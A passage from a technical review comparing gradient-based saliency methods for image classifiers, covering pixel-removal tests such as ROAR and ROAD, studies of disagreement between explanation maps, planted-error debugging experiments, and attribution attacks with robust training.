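The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone, and the third is the class information the mask adds when the altered image is already known. If the removed pixels are filled with a fixed colour, one can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

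Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed eight kinds of map by applying Hooker and colleagues' formulas to integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They then trained networks on the masks alone, without pixel values. For averaged integrated gradients, these networks reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for networks that saw the full images. The masks therefore leaked information about the class, which may also help to explain why accuracy on Birdsnap stayed so high after the pixels SmoothGrad scored highest were removed.

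To hide the mask, they fill each hole with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours get weights of ⅙ and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, a system of linear equations determines all their values together. For the four versions of integrated gradients, the rankings with retraining, from best to worst, were:

| Filling | Most important pixels removed first | Least important pixels removed first |
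|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | Single, variance, squares, mean | Mean, single, squares, variance |
| Neighbours | Mean, single, squares, variance | Mean, single, squares, variance |

When removed pixels are filled in from their neighbours, plain averaging ranks first and the squared and variance forms rank last, the reverse of the ROAR grouping. Even with a fixed fill colour, the single map outperforms both forms on CIFAR-10, so Hooker and colleagues' result doesn't hold on this dataset of much smaller images. The reversal doesn't extend to every base map, since the mean of squared guided maps was still among the best when Rong and colleagues removed the most important pixels first. They did not test the plain gradient.

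Across all eight methods, neighbour filling raised the rank correlation between the two removal orders from −0.01 to 0.61. It also raised the correlation between results with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels are removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99 per cent, and call the resulting method ROAD (RemOve And Debias).

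Rong and colleagues report in their appendix, however, that neighbour filling without retraining lowered the correlation between removal orders on Food-101 from 0.32 to −0.03. They point out that the methods score very similarly on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. They also filled the removed pixels on CIFAR-10 with a generative network, which hid the mask even better than neighbour filling. If leakage were the main cause of the disagreement, the two orders should then have agreed even more, but their correlation was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without it. This may be partly because the generative network invents details when much of the image is missing.

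### Squared gradients without retraining

The pixel-removal scores in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* favour squares again. The experiments use 10,000 ImageNet images and no retraining. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the network's performance as the top pixels disappear, so lower is better. The insertion score adds the top pixels instead, and higher is better. Each cell gives the unsquared result and then the squared one:

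| Averaged quantity | ResNet-50, deletion | ViT-B/16, deletion | ViT-B/16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient over Gaussian noise | .179, .157 | .213, .209 | .230, .375 |
| Gradient along the line to the baseline | .182, .168 | .210, .186 | .227, .401 |
| The same, multiplied by the input | .204, .187 | .239, .211 | .227, .396 |

The improvement in insertion on the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, is large. Squaring also lowers every deletion score, by .014 to .028 in five of the six comparisons and by .004 in the sixth, Gaussian noise on the transformer. Each score has an uncertainty of about .01, so the .004 difference is well within the uncertainty. SpectralLens, which averages squared gradients over many noise scales, has the lowest deletion score on the transformer (.149), but on ResNet-50 it does worse than SmoothGrad-squared at a single noise scale (.169 against .157).

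The comparison also puts the unsquared maps at a disadvantage, because the paper ranks their pixels by the negative of the gradient. It cites a minus sign in its Fourier formula, but that sign is part of the expression for the gradient and is not a reason to reverse the map. The table therefore compares squares with reversed signed rankings and has no row for the absolute value of SmoothGrad. As with ROAR, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from ignoring signs and how much from squaring before averaging.

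To examine the role of spatial spread, the paper也 repeats the test on ResNet-50 with small patches in place of single pixels, and reports that the trends remain. However, with patches of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 pixels, an unsquared method has the lowest deletion score. The paper presents these scores as a check on its theory, not as a ranking of the methods.

### Higher-order derivatives as an explanation

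Seo and colleagues conjectured that higher-order derivatives are connected with good explanations. ROAR's results count against a broad version of this, because SmoothGrad's Taylor series also has higher-order terms and SmoothGrad does worse than chance. VarGrad's results on all three datasets fit a narrower version, that the variation of the gradient around an image marks the informative pixels.

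But the variance forms of the other two base maps need not rely on higher-order derivatives of the score to do well. A guided map is generally not a derivative of the score, so the Taylor series for VarGrad does not describe its variance, yet this form has the lowest accuracy of any on Birdsnap. For integrated gradients with a linear score $S = w \cdot x$, the attribution at a noisy copy is $w_i(x_i + \varepsilon_i - x'_i)$, which has variance $\sigma^2 w_i^2$. All the second derivatives are zero, but the variance still ranks the features correctly by the size of their weights.

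The filtering experiment by Muzellec and colleagues suggests another way for SmoothGrad to match the scores of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared. SmoothGrad did as well as both after they removed fine spatial detail from the gradients, without changing how it averages over noise.

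## Observed similarity between maps, and shared vulnerability

Removal tests score each method separately. One can also compare two methods' maps of the same prediction, or change the network or the input and see which maps change together.

Agreement between two maps can have several causes. For a linear score with weights $(3, -1, 2)$ at the input $(0.1, 5, 1)$, the gradient map and SmoothGrad are both $(3, -1, 2)$, while gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline are both $(0.3, -5, 2)$. When features are ranked by absolute value, the rank correlation is 1 within each pair of maps and −1 between the pairs, even though all four maps describe the model correctly.

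### Tables, text and photographs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features come top, their order and their signs, but not their exact values. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods, including the gradient map, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

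Two of their datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven features describing criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 features describing loan applicants. On both, they explained a logistic regression and a network with four hidden ReLU layers. The gradient map agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues found the same grouping on two other tables.

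For logistic regression, this result follows from the formulas, because the gradient map and SmoothGrad are both proportional to $w_i$, and the other two methods are proportional to $w_i x_i$ if the baseline is zero. The result for the network is more informative, because its gradient can match SmoothGrad only if it changes little over the range of the noise. Comparing a gradient map with SmoothGrad therefore tests whether the gradient is stable, but doesn't independently confirm which features matter.

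Some of the measures also need to be compared with chance. Two random sets of five features out of seven share 71 per cent of their members on average, and never less than 60 per cent. This probably explains part of the higher values for overlap among the top five features that Krishna and colleagues report on COMPAS. Random rankings would place only 14 per cent of the top five in the same position on average.

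The methods grouped differently on text. On an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic, all the gradient-based methods correlated well with one another, though integrated gradients correlated least with the rest. The gradient map and gradient × input shared 61 per cent of their top 11 words, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance. Multiplying by the input may matter less for text because word embeddings differ less in scale than the values in different columns of a table.

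On photographs, the agreement nearly disappeared. For ResNet-18, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad across all pixels was 0.001, and Krishna and colleagues describe similarly high disagreement for other pairs of gradient-based methods. They used 400 steps for integrated gradients and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, so poor sampling probably isn't the cause.

The two methods can find similar pixels important and still have a signed rank correlation near zero. Image classifiers usually receive pixel values shifted to a mean of about zero. If each value is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its weight, then $w_i$ and $w_i x_i$ have a signed rank correlation of zero even for a linear score, although their absolute values still correlate. This may explain the 0.001, since the paper's definition of the rank correlation leaves open whether signs count.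 It can't explain a disagreement between the gradient map and SmoothGrad, because neither multiplies by the input. The erratic gradient that Smilkov and colleagues observed is a more likely cause of that disagreement.

Agreement between explanation methods also depends on how the model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement controllable during training, so two methods that agree on one network may not agree as closely on another.

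### Depth and resolution

Krishna and colleagues found much higher agreement on photographs between LIME and KernelSHAP, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods scored image segments instead of pixels. Gradient-based methods may likewise agree more on regions than on single pixels.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) developed a way to compare methods by region. They combined four photographs into a 2 × 2 grid and computed a map for the class of one photograph. The localisation score is the fraction of positive attribution that falls on that photograph, so a uniform map scores 0.25. They also applied every method at several depths, treating the output of an intermediate layer as the input to the rest of the network.

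*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the work to seven convolutional networks and correlated the localisation scores of different methods on VGG19. At the input layer, the gradient-based methods correlated moderately to strongly with one another, but Grad-CAM and its relatives correlated poorly with all methods. At the final convolutional layer, all the methods correlated moderately to strongly.

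These correlations are between scores, not maps, and two maps can put the same share of attribution on a photograph while highlighting different parts of it. Some grids may also be easy for every method, which would raise the correlation even between unrelated methods.

For some networks, the agreement at the final layer follows from the architecture. In a ResNet, only an average over positions and a linear layer remain after the last convolution. Let $A_{kp}$ be the output of channel $k$ at position $p$, $N$ the number of positions and $w_k$ the weight of channel $k$ for the class. Then

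$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p\sum_k w_k A_{kp} + b$$

The rest of the network is linear, so gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give position $p$ the value $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k A_{kp}$, summed over channels. Grad-CAM gives the same value but sets negative results to zero. The gradient map and guided backpropagation also equal each other, but they give every position the same value, $w_k/N$, so they contain no information about location. VGG19 still has several dense layers after this point, so the methods do not agree exactly on it.

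Rao and colleagues also blurred integrated gradients and gradient × input at the input layer with a Gaussian kernel and compared the results with Grad-CAM at the final layer. The rank correlations between localisation scores were:

| Kernel width in pixels | None | 17 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | .30 | .47 | .74 | .78 | .72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | .16 | .22 | .46 | .48 | .44 |
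| Gradient × input, VGG19 | .20 | .26 | .44 | .41 | .31 |
| Gradient × input, ResNet152 | .10 | .10 | .18 | .16 | .07 |

(The paper's text gives an increase from 0.34 to 0.80 for the first row, which differs slightly from its table.) The whole grid is 448 pixels wide, so the most effective kernels cover a large part of one photograph. On VGG19, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM evidently share a coarse pattern that fine detail hides.

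Gradient × input gained little from blurring on ResNet152. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which centres the values inside a network and moves part of the evidence into bias terms. When they added batch normalisation to VGG19 to check this, larger blurring kernels no longer gave a systematic improvement. This fits the earlier theory that gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline in a ReLU network without biases, so the two should differ more where biases contribute more to the output.

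Noise-averaged integrated gradients localised worse than blurred integrated gradients on both VGG11 and ResNet-18, using 15 noisy copies of the input and the best noise level between 1 and 30 per cent. The same was true of gradient × input on VGG11. This is expected because averaging over noise doesn't blur the map itself.

### Planted errors

Saliency methods can also be compared by how they react to an error of known origin, since methods that measure the same thing should react alike. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues planted several such errors. In one case, they pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures classified the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background.

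They compared each map with two masks using SSIM. The first mask is 1 on the background and 0 on the animal. The second weights the first by the method's own map of the background without the animal. In another experiment, they explained Fashion-MNIST images with a network trained on them and with a network trained on handwritten digits, then computed the rank correlation between the two maps. Each average covers 190 inputs:

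| Method | SSIM, plain mask | SSIM, weighted mask | Rank correlation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | .62 | .83 | .001 |
| SmoothGrad | .63 | .83 | .001 |
| Gradient × input | .69 | .85 | .002 |
| Integrated gradients | .70 | .85 | −.003 |
| Square of the SmoothGrad map | .06 | .89 | .37 |
| VarGrad | .08 | .98 | .37 |
| Guided backpropagation | .58 | .82 | .51 |
| DeconvNet | .60 | .83 | .03 |

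The gradient map again pairs with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients. But the differences between these two pairs are small, and guided backpropagation and DeconvNet have nearly the same SSIM scores. The background affected all the methods, so the experiment separates them only weakly.

The squared map in the fifth row is the square of the mean gradient, not SmoothGrad-squared. It therefore contains none of the variance that VarGrad measures, so the apparent relationship between the two needs careful interpretation. Yet squaring reduces the SSIM with the plain mask from .63 to .06.

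Brightness is part of the reason, because one factor in SSIM compares the mean values $a$ and $b$ of two image windows and is close to $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. Where the mask is 1 and the map is 0.2, this factor is 0.38. Squaring the map lowers 0.2 to 0.04 and the factor to 0.08, but doesn't change how the pixels rank by absolute value. The two rows may therefore match in this column because both maps consist mostly of values near zero.

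The last column also shows how much signs can affect the comparison. Squaring the SmoothGrad map, which removes its signs, raises the rank correlation between networks from .001 to .37, the same value as for VarGrad, which also has no signs. When Adebayo and colleagues used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet as the second network, both correlations fell to within 0.03 of zero, while guided backpropagation kept a correlation of .25. The guided backpropagation map is partly a copy of the input, so some agreement between unrelated networks is expected.

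Two other planted errors are less informative. In the first, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared maps of the mislabelled images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM between the two sets of maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method. Separate training runs therefore gave visually similar maps, but none of the methods clearly revealed the wrong label. The second error, resetting upper layers of VGG-16, again separated guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and several LRP variants from the methods that use true gradients.

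Adebayo and colleagues use randomisation tests to identify two groups among the methods that do well. The first contains the gradient map, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, LIME and SHAP. The second contains integrated gradients and methods that approximate gradient × input. Grouping VarGrad with the gradient map makes sense if the criterion is dependence on the weights, but their maps need not look alike, and they behave quite differently in the table above.

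A useful control for all these comparisons would be to take the same image and compute one method's map on the trained network and the other method's map on an unrelated network. Any remaining agreement would come from the image or the general architecture, not from what the trained network had learned.

### Attacks on one map that distort another

An attribution attack changes an image slightly so that the predicted class stays the same but the map changes a lot. If an attack designed for one method also distorts another method's map, both methods probably depend on the same local features of the network.

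*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* reports such a test on 200 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues designed each attack against the plain gradient map only, then recomputed the other maps on the altered image. Integrated gradients changed more than either SmoothGrad or a variant of it with uniform noise. Their implementation multiplies the gradient and both noise-based maps by the input, so the difference must come from where each method averages the gradient, not from that multiplication.

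The small network shows why such an attack may or may not transfer. Move the input from $(1.05, 1)$ to $(0.95, 1)$, which crosses the kink $x_1 = x_2$. Then give the second unit a bias of −½ and move from $(1.55, 1)$ to $(1.45, 1)$, which crosses the shifted kink. With σ = 1 for SmoothGrad, the maps change as follows:

| Method | No bias | Bias of −½ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (0, 2) → (0.95, 1) | (0, 2) → (1.45, 1) |
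| Integrated gradients | (0, 2) → (0.95, 1) | (1.41, 1.09) → (1.45, 1) |
| SmoothGrad × input | (0.43, 1.44) → (0.41, 1.40) | (0.70, 1.48) → (0.69, 1.44) |

Without the bias, the kink passes through the baseline, so the whole line from baseline to input changes sides and the attack transfers completely. With the bias, only the last tenth of the line was on the far side before the attack, so integrated gradients barely changes. How well an attack transfers therefore depends on the network's kinks as well as on the two methods. SmoothGrad hardly changes in either case because a small move changes a unit's probability of being on by only a few per cent.

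Low transfer to SmoothGrad does not make it unrelated to the gradient. SmoothGrad resists small changes of any kind, including attacks aimed directly at it. Wang and colleagues measured such direct attacks over a range of sizes, from 2 to 16 grey levels per pixel value. Dividing their totals by the width of the range (on a logarithmic scale) gives the average similarity between the original and attacked maps:

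| Measure | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cosine distance | .31 | .25 | .16 |
| ImageNet, rank correlation | .58 | .63 | .69 |
| CIFAR-10, cosine distance | .23 | .20 | .21 |
| CIFAR-10, rank correlation | .62 | .65 | .56 |

The order on ImageNet is the same as in the transfer test, so general robustness may explain much of the transfer result. A better measure of how closely the methods are related would compare the damage from a transferred attack with the damage from a direct attack and from random noise of the same size. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad shows no clear advantage and has the lowest rank correlation, but Wang and colleagues used half as much noise there, relative to the pixel range.

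### When smoothing guarantees stability

The theory behind the experiment compares worst cases. Suppose the score never exceeds $F$ in size, its slope near the input is at most $L$, and the attack moves the input by at most $\delta$. Then the upper bound on how fast SmoothGrad can change is lower than the corresponding bound for the gradient map if

$$\sigma > \sqrt{\delta F / L}$$

This condition is hard to meet for photographs. Changing each of 150,528 pixel values by 4 grey levels moves the image by about 1,550, while SmoothGrad's noise on ImageNet has a σ of about 51. For a class probability, $F$ is at most 1, so the condition requires a slope of about 0.6 per grey level. At that slope, a move with a total length of less than two grey levels could raise the probability from 0 to 1. The raw score of a ReLU network usually has no finite $F$.

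The bound from the earlier section on C-LIME, $0.80\,G_{\max}/\sigma$ per unit of distance, does not require $F$. But over a distance of 1,550 it allows SmoothGrad to change by 24 times the largest possible gradient, although two averages of gradients can differ by at most twice that gradient. SmoothGrad's advantage on ImageNet is therefore an empirical result that neither bound explains, and attacks probably fall well short of the worst case.

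### Protecting several maps by changing the network

Wang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist attribution attacks. Their own method, Smooth Surface Regularization, penalises the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian of the training loss. They compared it with adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered images, and with IG-NORM, which penalises changes in integrated gradients alone. The table gives average cosine distances under one of the attacks, calculated as above:

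| Training | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad × input | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .23 | .20 | .21 | not listed |
| Smooth Surface Regularization | .15 | .12 | .12 | 81.2% |
| Adversarial training | .18 | .12 | .16 | 82.9% |
| IG-NORM | .04 | .02 | .04 | 49.5% |

The IG-NORM row is the most informative about how the methods are related. Its penalty applies only to integrated gradients, yet the other two maps became about as hard to distort as the integrated gradients map. One would expect this if the same changes in the network's gradient make all three maps unstable. But the network's training accuracy was only 49.5 per cent, so it may have learned a much simpler function, for which many methods would give stable maps.

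Smooth Surface Regularization does not directly penalise the kinks that switch the gradient in the small network. Its Hessian is

$$W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the raw class scores and $p$ contains the class probabilities. This is only the curvature that softmax adds. Training can reduce it by making the class gradients smaller or more alike, or by making the predictions more confident, without moving a single kink. The improvement across all three maps therefore doesn't show that they share a dependence on second derivatives of the raw score.
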